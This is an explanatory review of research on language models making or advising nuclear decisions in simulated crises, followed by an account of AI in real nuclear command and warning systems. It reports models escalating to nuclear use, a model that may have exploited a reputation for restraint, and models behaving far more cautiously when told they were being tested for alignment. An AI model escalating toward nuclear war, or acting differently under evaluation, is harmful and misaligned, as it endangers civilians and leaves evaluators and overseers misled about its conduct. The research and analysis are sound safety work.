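Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. It chose the action from a list of 30, which was based on the escalation ladder that the strategist Herman Kahn described in 1965 and ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the actions from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen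 action with a more violent one to simulate a technical failure or an unauthorised act, and only the side that had the accident was told about it.

King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports the best-known result. At least one side used nuclear signalling in every game, and both sides did in 95 per cent of them. Nuclear signalling here means alerts, posturing and demonstrations, without an attack. Real governments signal too, as Putin did in February 2022, so this figure is weak evidence of whether the models would fire. The table shows how far each model went.

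| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic strike or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each model filled 14 seats, 12 against rivals and two against itself, so one seat changes a model's percentages by about 7 points. At least one side reached the tactical level in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 per cent. The figure for mutual signalling is also 95 per cent, so the two are easy to confuse.

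Even the tactical figures may overstate how often a side used a nuclear weapon. The ladder ranks threatening a strategic strike (850) above tactical nuclear use (450), so a side that went straight to the threat would count as having crossed the tactical threshold. Claude described one such threat as "staying below actual nuclear use".

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but the accident rule turned two of its lesser choices into all-out war. One was a final nuclear warning, at 950 on the escalation scale. The other, in a different game, was an expanded nuclear campaign, at 725, which GPT-5.2 had described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accidents represent brinkmanship fairly, because a side that has already escalated to 950 has almost no room for error.

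### Deadlines and concessions

GPT-5.2 played very differently in the twelve games that had a stated time limit. Without a deadline, it seldom went beyond signalling and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it crossed the tactical threshold every time and won six of eight games. If deadlines made no difference, there would be about a 3 per cent chance of all six wins falling in the deadline games. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline, but only two of six with one.

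The games with deadlines also had different plots from those without, including one about a regime fighting for survival, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the plot. A last turn also differs from a real deadline because nobody can retaliate after the game ends, while a leader who launched just before an ultimatum expired would still have to face the consequences.

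The other models failed to predict the change. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to winning. It thought GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening and expected a nuclear demonstration at most. GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 had built a reputation for restraint and then exploited it. But in the game Payne describes turn by turn, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear campaign on its last turn and then chose to carry it out. Gemini had stopped believing its announcements, which could have happened without GPT-5.2 planning to deceive it.

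Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a token one to surrender, and no model chose any of them in the tournament. The mildest action the models chose was returning to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. A losing side sometimes fought less hard.

Opponents seldom backed down after a nuclear move. Payne counted 268 nuclear moves with a visible response, and the opponent de-escalated after 25 per cent of them. The rate was 18 per cent for moves at the tactical threshold. Payne concludes that nuclear threats mostly provoked counter-escalation, contrary to what Schelling's theory of credible threats would suggest. Showing that the nuclear element caused this would also require the de-escalation rate after conventional moves, because the players may rarely back down after any kind of move.

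In the three games in which a model faced itself, the outcome depended heavily on the model. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by turn 4, and their game ended by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond signalling, even though one side was slowly losing territory.

### Asking models for advice

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models for recommendations, rather than having them play the leaders as in Payne's games. The team came from CSIS, a research institute in Washington, and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, of which 76 were about how far to escalate in a crisis. For these, a model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force,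 or using nuclear force.

The researchers put different real countries in the decision-maker's role and, in some versions, added sentences that increased the pressure. They shuffled the options and asked eight models every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

The share of answers on escalation that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all, in 58 per cent.

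The same model often gave different answers to the same prompt. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. This is a demanding standard, since a model that gave its most common answer 85 per cent of the time would meet it on only about 44 per cent of prompts. But some disagreements were serious. On 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did so on 42 per cent, and most of its nuclear recommendations came on prompts where it also gave a non-nuclear answer.

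The models' choices varied widely with the country they were advising. On average they chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. These differences may reflect national policies rather than bias. Pakistan's policy is to threaten early nuclear use against a conventional attack, and a quarter of the answers the researchers examined for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. A good adviser would take such policies into account, but the benchmark has no correct answers, so it can't show whether the models did so sensibly.

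Pressure had less effect. In one version, the researchers added that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points, GPT-5.2's by 4.2 and GLM's by 4.1. The other five models' rates did not change significantly.

Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against using the results to rank the models. The results on other topics support this warning. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but turned down arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. The models barely differed on whether a country should build nuclear weapons, recommending against it in at least 99 per cent of answers.

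### Japanese, scrutiny and the victims' nationality

Changes unrelated to the military situation can also alter a model's decision. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise an invented country called Alpha in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Alpha is competing with Beta for a resource, has already armed its nuclear weapons and is about to play the final round. Beta has no nuclear weapons and can't retaliate, so a launch guarantees victory. The prompt never mentions civilians or morality.

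Touchent ran each combination of model, language and situation 30 times. When Alpha was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and no Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, its launch rate fell from 93 per cent in English to 17 per cent in Japanese. When a launch was Alpha's only way to win, the language made little difference to Sonnet's rate, which was 97 per cent in English and 90 per cent in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 53 per cent in English to 13 per cent in Japanese when Alpha was already certain to win. Five other models showed no such effect, and four of those launched almost every time in any language.

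To test whether the language of the prompt or of the reasoning was responsible, Touchent told Sonnet which language to reason in. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. Translating only the prompt had a much smaller effect. When reasoning in Japanese, Sonnet often mentioned the moral consequences of a launch. It also rarely launched when it used moral language in English. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings may have shaped the model's associations, but nobody outside the AI companies can check the training data.

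Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of the English runs in the main experiment, but in 93 per cent when the prompt included an added instruction to write its analysis in English. The situation and the language were the same in both cases, which makes all these rates hard to take literally.

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) studied the effect of telling a model that it is being tested. It covered 20 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, which are newer than those in Payne's tournament or the benchmark. Each model played a leader deciding whether to start a full-scale war to force another government to change its policy. The prompt described the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost each as low or high, and did not mention nuclear weapons. The model then rated its willingness to start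 the war from 0 to 100.

In half of the 12,800 trials, Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" at the beginning. Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest influence on the scores of 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12 when it was added, mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support.

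This shows that a model can look much safer in an announced safety test than it would given the same facts without the announcement. It doesn't show that the models were hiding warlike intentions. The added sentence mentions human values, so it may work partly as an instruction to think about them, and Chupilkin's design can't separate that from the effect of being told about the test.

An informal test of even newer models suggests that the nationality of the potential victims can also influence a model's decision. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) asked whether a country should destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of its civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 runs when the strike would kill Americans, but it struck in 27 of 32 when the victims would be Chinese or Iranian, and in 21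 when their nationality was invented. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. The scenario doesn't require a nuclear weapon, despite the title, and a blog post with a few dozen runs is weak evidence about any model. The result is still a reason to doubt that games between invented countries predict what a model would do for real ones.

### How the models compare with people

None of these studies shows whether people would have done better. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, March 2026) compared six models with graduate students who had taken part in four training exercises. Three exercises concerned international tensions over the Arctic, Taiwan and the Middle East, and the fourth concerned a wildfire in the United States. Groups of students played governments or organisations and chose economic, security and political actions from short lists. Every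 exercise except the wildfire had two rounds. The models received the same briefings and lists.

In the first round, the models matched the students' choices 25 to 54 per cent of the time, with Gemini and Claude the closest. In the second round, this fell to 16 to 33 per cent. Each list had three to six options, so picking at random would match the students about 17 to 33 per cent of the time, which means the models' second-round choices were of very little use for predicting the students' choices.

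A low match between the models' and students' choices doesn't mean that the models were more dangerous. Both groups chose more severe actions in the second round, and the models' explanations stressed cooperation and stability. It is also unclear how often a second group of students would have agreed with the first. The comparison casts doubt on whether a government could use models to forecast what human leaders would do, at least beyond the opening moves. It provides less evidence about nuclear decisions, because the students weren't making any and can't represent the leaders who would.

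### Why the findings diverge

Three of these experiments had GPT-5.2 make or recommend decisions about nuclear weapons, with very different results. It launched in 93 to 100 per cent of Touchent's runs, reached the tactical level in 64 per cent of its seats in Payne's tournament, and recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers on the benchmark. Since the model was the same, most of the difference must come from the tests.

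Payne's figure is higher than the benchmark's partly because the two count differently. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a side was counted if it made even one nuclear move. A player with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games. The benchmark counts single answers, so its figure should be much lower, but the gap is too large for this to be the only explanation.

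What the game rewards probably matters most. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) set up a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states and let the models decide their own goals. The models tested some weapons as demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided it again after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Then the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear war followed. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and also let the models write their own moves, so they don't claim to know which difference from Payne's design mattered.

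Payne's own transcripts support their suspicion. The scenario told one side that "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude cited that line as a reason to press its advantage. One leader's briefing described him as unpredictable, and Gemini, playing him, called its unpredictability a strategic asset. So some of what looks like a model's temperament comes from its prompt. Touchent's prompt goes further, telling the adviser that its leadership expects it to win and giving it a way to win with no downside.

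The scripts may help explain Payne's finding about concessions, since a model that treats the crisis as a contest with a winner has no reason to compromise. But they can't explain all of the models' behavior, because all three received similar scripts and GPT-5.2 was still far more restrained than the others when it had no deadline.

A fixed menu can also push a model towards choices it wouldn't have suggested. To check this, Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. The models chose it in 19 per cent of the answers on escalation and 39 per cent of the others, usually to attach conditions or combine two options. Reviewers judged that eight of the models' 40 proposed alternatives moved towards restraint and four towards more force. Menus therefore distort the results somewhat, but not enough to explain a difference between 2 and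 64 per cent.

Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked plainly about nuclear use. Every model answers when the decision is framed as a game, but the answers may reflect how the models think games should be played. Wording matters even in much simpler cases. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) shows that changing how the instructions describe a prisoner's dilemma changes how often models cooperate, although the payoffs stay the same.

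Using real countries can also change the results. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes running hundreds of simulations of American wars with China and Russia. He gave the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human war games. Nuclear use appeared mostly when a side was about to lose the conventional war in the region, and it usually stayed limited. Keay notes that this agrees with his own exercises with people. The agreement is weaker evidence because the model had been given similar material.

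Repeating the games reduces the effect of random variation but does not correct a model's biases. The 43 per cent agreement in the benchmark means that any single run can mislead, and Payne played most pairings of models and scenarios only once. But League and Dawson point out that running one model a thousand times only measures its biases more precisely. In their Napoleonic games, the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the state of the war, so more runs would have repeated the invasion.

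Researchers also disagree about how much of the tendency to escalate lies in the models themselves. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training data. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. A model trained on these texts would sound more ruthless than the officials who wrote some of them. Payne thinks that the later stage of training, in which people reward a model for helpful and harmless answers, explains GPT-5.2's restraint, and that a deadline can overcome that restraint.

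Both explanations are plausible, but neither alone would predict that GPT-5.2 nearly always launches in one experiment and almost never does in another. League and Dawson propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one fixed version of a model, varying only whether it has a set goal and whether it chooses from a menu. This would cost little and settle more than another tournament would.

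Awareness of being tested is harder to correct for. All of these prompts are recognisable as exercises, and the models may detect this. Real use could be more dangerous than the results suggest if models behave better under scrutiny, as they did in Chupilkin's study, or safer if they treat the exercise as fiction in which nobody dies. The experiments can't show which effect is larger.

### From playing a game to advising a leader

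There is good evidence that language models escalate in games that have a winner and a list of military moves. The benchmark is better evidence about the advice they would give, and its results are less alarming. An adviser that behaved as the models did on the benchmark would almost never propose a nuclear attack but would quite often propose a nuclear threat. No experts have answered the same questions, so it is unknown whether human advisers would propose either less often. Jensen and colleagues also caution that a system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the plain models they tested.

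Inconsistent advice may be a bigger problem than aggressive advice. On 42 per cent of the escalation prompts, DeepSeek gave both a nuclear and a non-nuclear recommendation within five attempts. An official who wanted support for a nuclear threat could ask again and show the president only the answer that supported it. In *Position*, Matlin (2026) lists "decision laundering" among the dangers of war games run by language models, and argues that no such game should inform policy until someone has made an auditable case that it is safe to use.

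None of these experiments tested whether the advice would sway a leader, because no person received it. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems could do harm by amplifying leaders' mental blind spots and flooding them with information. One concern is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for errors, as when a driver follows a navigation system onto a closed road. The evidence from earlier cases is mixed. American officers in June 1980 didn't believe their screens, while many players in Schneider's war game relied on a cyber weapon because they had been briefed that it would probably work.

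An experiment could test whether a model's advice changes people's decisions. Researchers could give some teams in a crisis game a model that recommends a nuclear threat, give others one that recommends waiting, and give the rest no model. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of people and models working together, but so far the tests have measured only the models' responses, without measuring how people act on them.

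Such an experiment should also record what the players believe, because a model could influence a leader without recommending anything. Suppose a leader would strike first if an attack seemed more than 40 per cent likely, and currently puts the chance at 20 per cent. An intelligence summary that raised the estimate to 50 per cent would lead to a strike, even if it never mentioned nuclear weapons. The benchmark's multiple-choice questions can't detect this kind of error. Payne's tournament did record forecasts, but the models' worst mistakes there were in the opposite direction, as they expected restraint from an opponent that was about to escalate.

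## Official records of AI in nuclear command, warning and military advice

No public record shows a real leader taking a language model's advice about nuclear weapons, although models have advised imaginary governments in hundreds of thousands of test runs. AI is getting closer to nuclear decisions in other ways. In March 2026 Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret large amounts of data. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) cites this testimony and argues that laws and diplomacy are failing to keep pace.

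Six months earlier, Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, had found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Shanahan, a retired general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Both statements can be true, because much of Strategic Command's work lies outside the formal launch procedure. For example, software that sorts satellite images for a briefing isn't part of that procedure, but the briefing may affect what a commander later recommends. Shanahan thought AI would almost certainly influence decisions in this indirect way, and warned that leaders might not know it had shaped their understanding of events.

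### Where AI can enter

American doctrine divides nuclear command into five jobs: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces after a decision. Experts at a February 2026 roundtable, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), added research, communications and maintenance. They thought AI in research was less risky, but that using it to advise decision-makers could be extremely dangerous. The public evidence on the United States, Russia and China is uneven:

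| Where AI could enter | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Documented: partly automatic radars. In development: software to reject false missile tracks | No detailed public account | Inferred: AI in new radars and satellites |
| Combining warning data | Planned: Pentagon project announced in 2026 | No detailed public account | Inferred from official aims for early warning |
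| Advice to leaders | Documented aim: faster decisions. No documented nuclear advice to a president | No documented use | Inferred from research papers |
| Communications and launch orders | Documented: AI in cyber defence | Documented but disputed: Perimeter, which predates modern AI | No documented use |
| Planning and upkeep | Documented: language models at national laboratories | No detailed public account | Inferred |
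| Delivery vehicles | Documented: preference for crews on nuclear bombers | In development: Poseidon torpedo, reportedly autonomous | Inferred: guidance of some missiles |
| Conventional operations | Documented: intelligence and planning against Iran | Reported: drones in Ukraine | Reported: drones and uncrewed vessels |

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the American warning system already uses partly automated radars to detect and track possible missiles, while human operators interpret the results. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it was a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for a system that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and identify connections that analysts might miss. Space Systems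 Command, which buys equipment for the US Space Force, considers AI necessary for the orbital missile interceptors it hopes to demonstrate by 2028.

Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI are still a fairly low priority for the Pentagon, behind conventional planning, intelligence analysis and office work. But they also report that AI is entering the cyber defence of the nuclear command network.

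China has published more about its aims than about its equipment. In a November 2025 white paper, it listed early warning, command and control, and rapid response among the capabilities it was building. In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, Saalman (2026) infers that AI would help Chinese commanders sort the data from their growing network of sensors. Technical journals, news outlets and manufacturers also connect AI to the DF-26 missile and to radars and bombers. These reports are useful leads, but they can mix equipment in service with prototypes and marketing claims. India has disclosed even less. A 2022 defence ministry report on military AI does not contain the word "nuclear".

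Public discussion of Russia's systems centres on Poseidon and Perimeter. SIPRI describes Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, as reportedly autonomous once at sea, while Horowitz notes that outsiders dispute how close it is to deployment. By contrast, the general in charge of the American bomber force said in 2016 that he wanted a crew on board the B-21, particularly for nuclear missions.

### Perimeter and the doubts about it

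Accounts of Perimeter, the Soviet system for ensuring retaliation, differ. In the account Horowitz considers most common, the system would look for signs of a nuclear attack and then try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order to attack.

Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, describes Perimeter as a more automatic system that would launch the remaining arsenal itself, so the two accounts disagree about whether a person has to take the final step. Ford, a former senior arms control official at the US State Department, believes that Russia still has Perimeter in service. Part of the evidence comes from interviews with Soviet officers and weapons specialists in the early 1990s, and Horowitz notes disagreement about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed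 the system. He does not count it as AI because it was not trained on data.

Perimeter could have made a crisis safer, because a leader who expected retaliation even after his own death would have less reason to launch on warning. But the system would be relying on sensors just when communications had failed and nobody could easily correct their errors. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* advises governments to avoid using AI for automated retaliation.

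Ford sees some logic in letting AI choose and attack targets once an all-out nuclear war has begun, because the main task would then be to destroy the enemy's remaining weapons quickly. Someone would still have to decide that the war had become all-out. If they were wrong, the AI could escalate a limited nuclear exchange into an all-out war.

### What an alarm tells an officer

Suppose that a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If *a* is the chance of an attack that day before any alarm, the chance that an alarm is real is

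0.99*a* / (0.99*a* + 0.001(1 − *a*)).

On a quiet day, *a* might be one in a million. An alarm then means an attack with a probability of only about 0.1 per cent. If a crisis has raised *a* to one in 100, the same alarm means an attack with a probability of about 91 per cent. Cutting false alarms tenfold changes both figures:

| False alarms | Quiet day | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One day in 1,000 | 0.1% | 91% |
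| One day in 10,000 | 1% | 99% |

The improvement would cut the chance of a false alarm during a 13-day crisis like the one over Cuba from about 1.3 per cent to 0.13 per cent. But officers would have more reason to believe any false alarm that still occurred. A leader who would launch only if an attack seemed more than 95 per cent likely would wait for confirmation under the old system but launch immediately under the new one. For that leader, the better system would raise the chance of an accidental launch during the crisis from zero to 0.13 per cent. For a leader with a threshold of 90 per cent, who would launch under either system, it would cut the chance by a factor of ten.

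Officers would also get less practice in doubting the machine. If false alarms fell from one every 1,000 days to one every 10,000, the gap between them would grow from about three years to about 27, which is longer than most military careers.

The figures also assume that the estimate of *a* is independent of the alarm. If the software behind the alarm had also written the intelligence summaries that made an attack seem likely, a single error could both raise *a* and set off the alarm.

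Combining data from several sensors creates a similar problem. In June 1980 American officers could check their screens against separate sensors. Suppose two independent sensor networks each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Both would do so on the same day only once in a million days. If a program that combines their data misreads both on one day in 10,000, double false alarms become about 100 times as common. In the crisis, the chance that a double alarm is false rises from about one in 10,000 to one in 100. A combined display is therefore much safer if officers can still see what each sensor reported.

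### Machine errors and decision time

Past false alarms often looked odd, like the changing missile totals of 1980 or the five missiles that Petrov doubted in 1983. Mistakes by a machine-learning system may look more plausible. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train a warning system on simulated attacks, because there is no large set of real ones, and that the system could err unpredictably in an event the simulations left out. An enemy might also tamper with the training data or feed the sensors false signals.

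In September 2025, Shanahan considered language models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved considerably since then, but a more capable model could give a more convincing explanation of a false alarm, whereas the faulty chip in 1980 produced only strange numbers. AI might also catch some of the old kinds of error. Agahi notes that it could search sensor readings for the unusual patterns that a broken part produces.

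Horowitz suggests that faster analysis could give leaders more time to think. But a participant in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable warned that delay is itself useful because it leaves room for diplomacy and second thoughts. Whether AI helps depends on how governments use the minutes it saves, since neither side will have more time to check an alarm if both act sooner. In 2025 the previous head of Strategic Command testified that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making".

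### Over-trust, under-trust and the second strike

The best experimental evidence on automation bias that Horowitz cites comes from the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. They found that people given a very reliable but imperfect computer aid for a monitoring task did worse than people without one. Those with the aid missed events that the computer failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice even when their training and fully accurate instruments contradicted it.

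Horowitz also mentions American Patriot missile crews who hit friendly aircraft in 2003 after trusting the system's identification of targets. His other example, the Air France crash of 2009, is less convincing. The autopilot had switched itself off before the crew lost control, so the accident is better evidence that pilots had come to depend on automation than that they obeyed it.

Horowitz expects trust in a new technology to follow a cycle. At first, people think it works better than it does, and automation bias is most dangerous. After accidents or disappointments, they trust it too little, even as it improves. During the American Civil War, for example, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading ones. A government that trusts good warning software too little might not use it to help spot a false alarm. With experience, people's expectations eventually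 match what the technology can do. Horowitz adds that slightly too little trust might be useful in missile warning, because it would keep officers checking.

AI may not follow this cycle as closely as rifles did, because developers replace models so often. Officers who have learned one model's weaknesses may have to start again with the next. Training can help, since Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people who know only a little about AI are the most likely to trust it too much.

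Horowitz mainly argues that a state's confidence in its second strike will determine how much risk it takes with AI. A state that expects its weapons to survive an attack gains little from automating its response, but one that fears losing them may accept a less reliable system because it is faster. He therefore thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan will be more tempted to automate than the United States. Autocratic leaders may also want automation because it makes them less dependent on officers who could refuse an order or join a coup.

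The argument is persuasive, but "confidence in a second strike" has to include confidence that the order to retaliate will get through. When the Soviet Union built Perimeter, it had missile submarines at sea and thousands of warheads. Its leaders worried more about dying before they could use these weapons than about losing them all.

Confidence can also change, for example if a rival starts using AI to look for hidden launchers. Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence to test his prediction. The United States has a very secure second strike and the best-documented military use of AI, but most of the documented uses are far from launch decisions, so they don't refute his prediction.

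### The case for AI in planning and advice

Some uses of AI are fairly uncontroversial. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees benefits in planning and in predicting when equipment will need repair, provided that people keep control of critical decisions. A maintenance program that wrongly recommends replacing a pump wastes money but doesn't create a false warning of a missile attack.

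Advice during a crisis is harder to judge. Ford believes a president with only minutes to respond would have to choose from a limited menu of prepared attack plans. AI might quickly remove a target near a city from one of these plans, add another target and estimate the civilian deaths. Ford thinks this could allow more moral judgement than the present system. Kimball wants to prohibit AI from selecting nuclear targets, either in advance or during a war.

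Ford and Kimball disagree partly because they compare AI with different alternatives. Ford compares it with a hurried president who has few options. Kimball also wants governments to abandon plans for prompt retaliation, so that a president would have hours or days to consult people. Ford's case is stronger as long as presidents have to decide quickly, but tools that make a fast nuclear decision easier might also reduce the pressure to give them more time.

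In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) proposes using AI to predict how an enemy would react. In one illustration, the United States destroys a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons. The model estimates a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks in return, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. Peters would treat these estimates as one input among several and leave the decision to people.

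Peters argues that it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it predicts better than people do, but nobody could establish that it does for this kind of event. Checking whether the nuclear risk was 12 per cent, rather than 2 or 30, would require many similar attacks on nuclear-armed countries, and there have been none. The Soviet VRYAN program produced similarly precise numbers that nobody could check. A model might still help planners by suggesting reactions they had overlooked, which doesn't require exact probabilities.

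### Conventional systems that feed the same picture

Ford worries more about AI in conventional war than in nuclear command. Software that searches for the fastest way to win a conventional battle might recommend destroying a headquarters that also controls nuclear missiles, which could cause inadvertent escalation. SIPRI is also concerned about systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. The United States, for example, uses the same satellites to detect nuclear and conventional attacks, so an AI-assisted cyberattack on them could look like an attempt to blind its nuclear forces.

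People may also approve a machine's choices too quickly to notice such a target. Ford cites a report that an operator of Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to identify targets, could approve 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it, which cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. Press reports describe Israeli officers treating recommendations from a system called Lavender as if a person had made them. Ford says he can't judge from outside whether users of either system approve its recommendations without scrutiny.

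The United States used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets in its 2026 war with Iran. A strike on a school in Minab on 28 February killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi cites it as a warning about acting on AI assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them. Faulty intelligence caused such disasters long before AI, so the case mainly shows what can happen when militaries speed up targeting without also speeding up verification.

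### Pledges of human control

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. By June 2025, SIPRI counted just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states as having made an explicit commitment of this kind. Russia has since made a similar statement. India's position is less specific, but it brings the number of states with a relevant public position to seven:

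| State | Public position | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions (2022, repeated in 2026) | A later administration can change the policy |
| Britain and France | Human control over all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions (2022, jointly with the United States) | No mention of AI |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Broader wording in 2025 |
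| Russia | A "decisive role" for human judgement (2026) | No detail on how this works |
| Pakistan | Endorsement of an international text on human control of nuclear use (2024) | Not binding |
| India | Human judgement over autonomous weapons (2025); nuclear use only on the order of a political council (2003) | No specific pledge on AI in nuclear command |

Israel has made no comparable pledge. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law instead provides for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. The law doesn't make clear whether a machine or an officer would launch it.

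The American, British and French pledges include *informing* a decision, so they should apply to warning and advice as well as to the launch. The statement by Biden and Xi concerns only the decision itself. A 2024 American law makes it policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. If AI wrote the warning report and the recommendation, and a president then approved the recommendation, that would satisfy both the joint statement and the law.

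Some of the official language on human control has become weaker. Shanahan notes that the State Department's draft declaration on military AI in 2023 required human control of nuclear decisions, but the final version left out nuclear weapons. In its 2025 white paper, China called for human control over "relevant weapons systems" without naming nuclear ones. Saalman regards this as a return to an older, vaguer formula. The wording makes China's pledge to Biden easier to reinterpret but doesn't cancel it, because nuclear weapons could be among the relevant systems.

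In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution urging nuclear-armed states to publish policies that keep command systems that use AI under human control and prevent those systems from initiating the use of nuclear weapons on their own. Such resolutions aren't binding, and negotiators at the NPT review later dropped the subject from their draft.

### What human control requires, and who could check it

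SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) found that governments have no shared definition of "human control", "human in the loop" (a person has to approve an action) or "human on the loop" (a person supervises and can intervene). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that human control may mean little if leaders depend on AI assessments or have too little time to question them.

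Having a human in the loop does not guarantee that false alarms will be caught. Suppose again that a system gives one false alarm every 1,000 days. An officer who catches 90 per cent of them will let one through about every 27 years. If the officer comes to trust the system and catches only 10 per cent, one will get through about every three years. To catch errors, officers need time, authority to disagree, training in how the system fails, and evidence that hasn't passed through the same software. Shanahan would also require analysts to disclose when they have used generative AI in work that supports nuclear options.

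Suppliers can also affect how a military uses their models. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable suggested that AI companies should refuse to let their systems control nuclear launches. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, though not about nuclear launch, shows how hard it may be to enforce such limits, since a government that rejects one supplier's conditions can look for another. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

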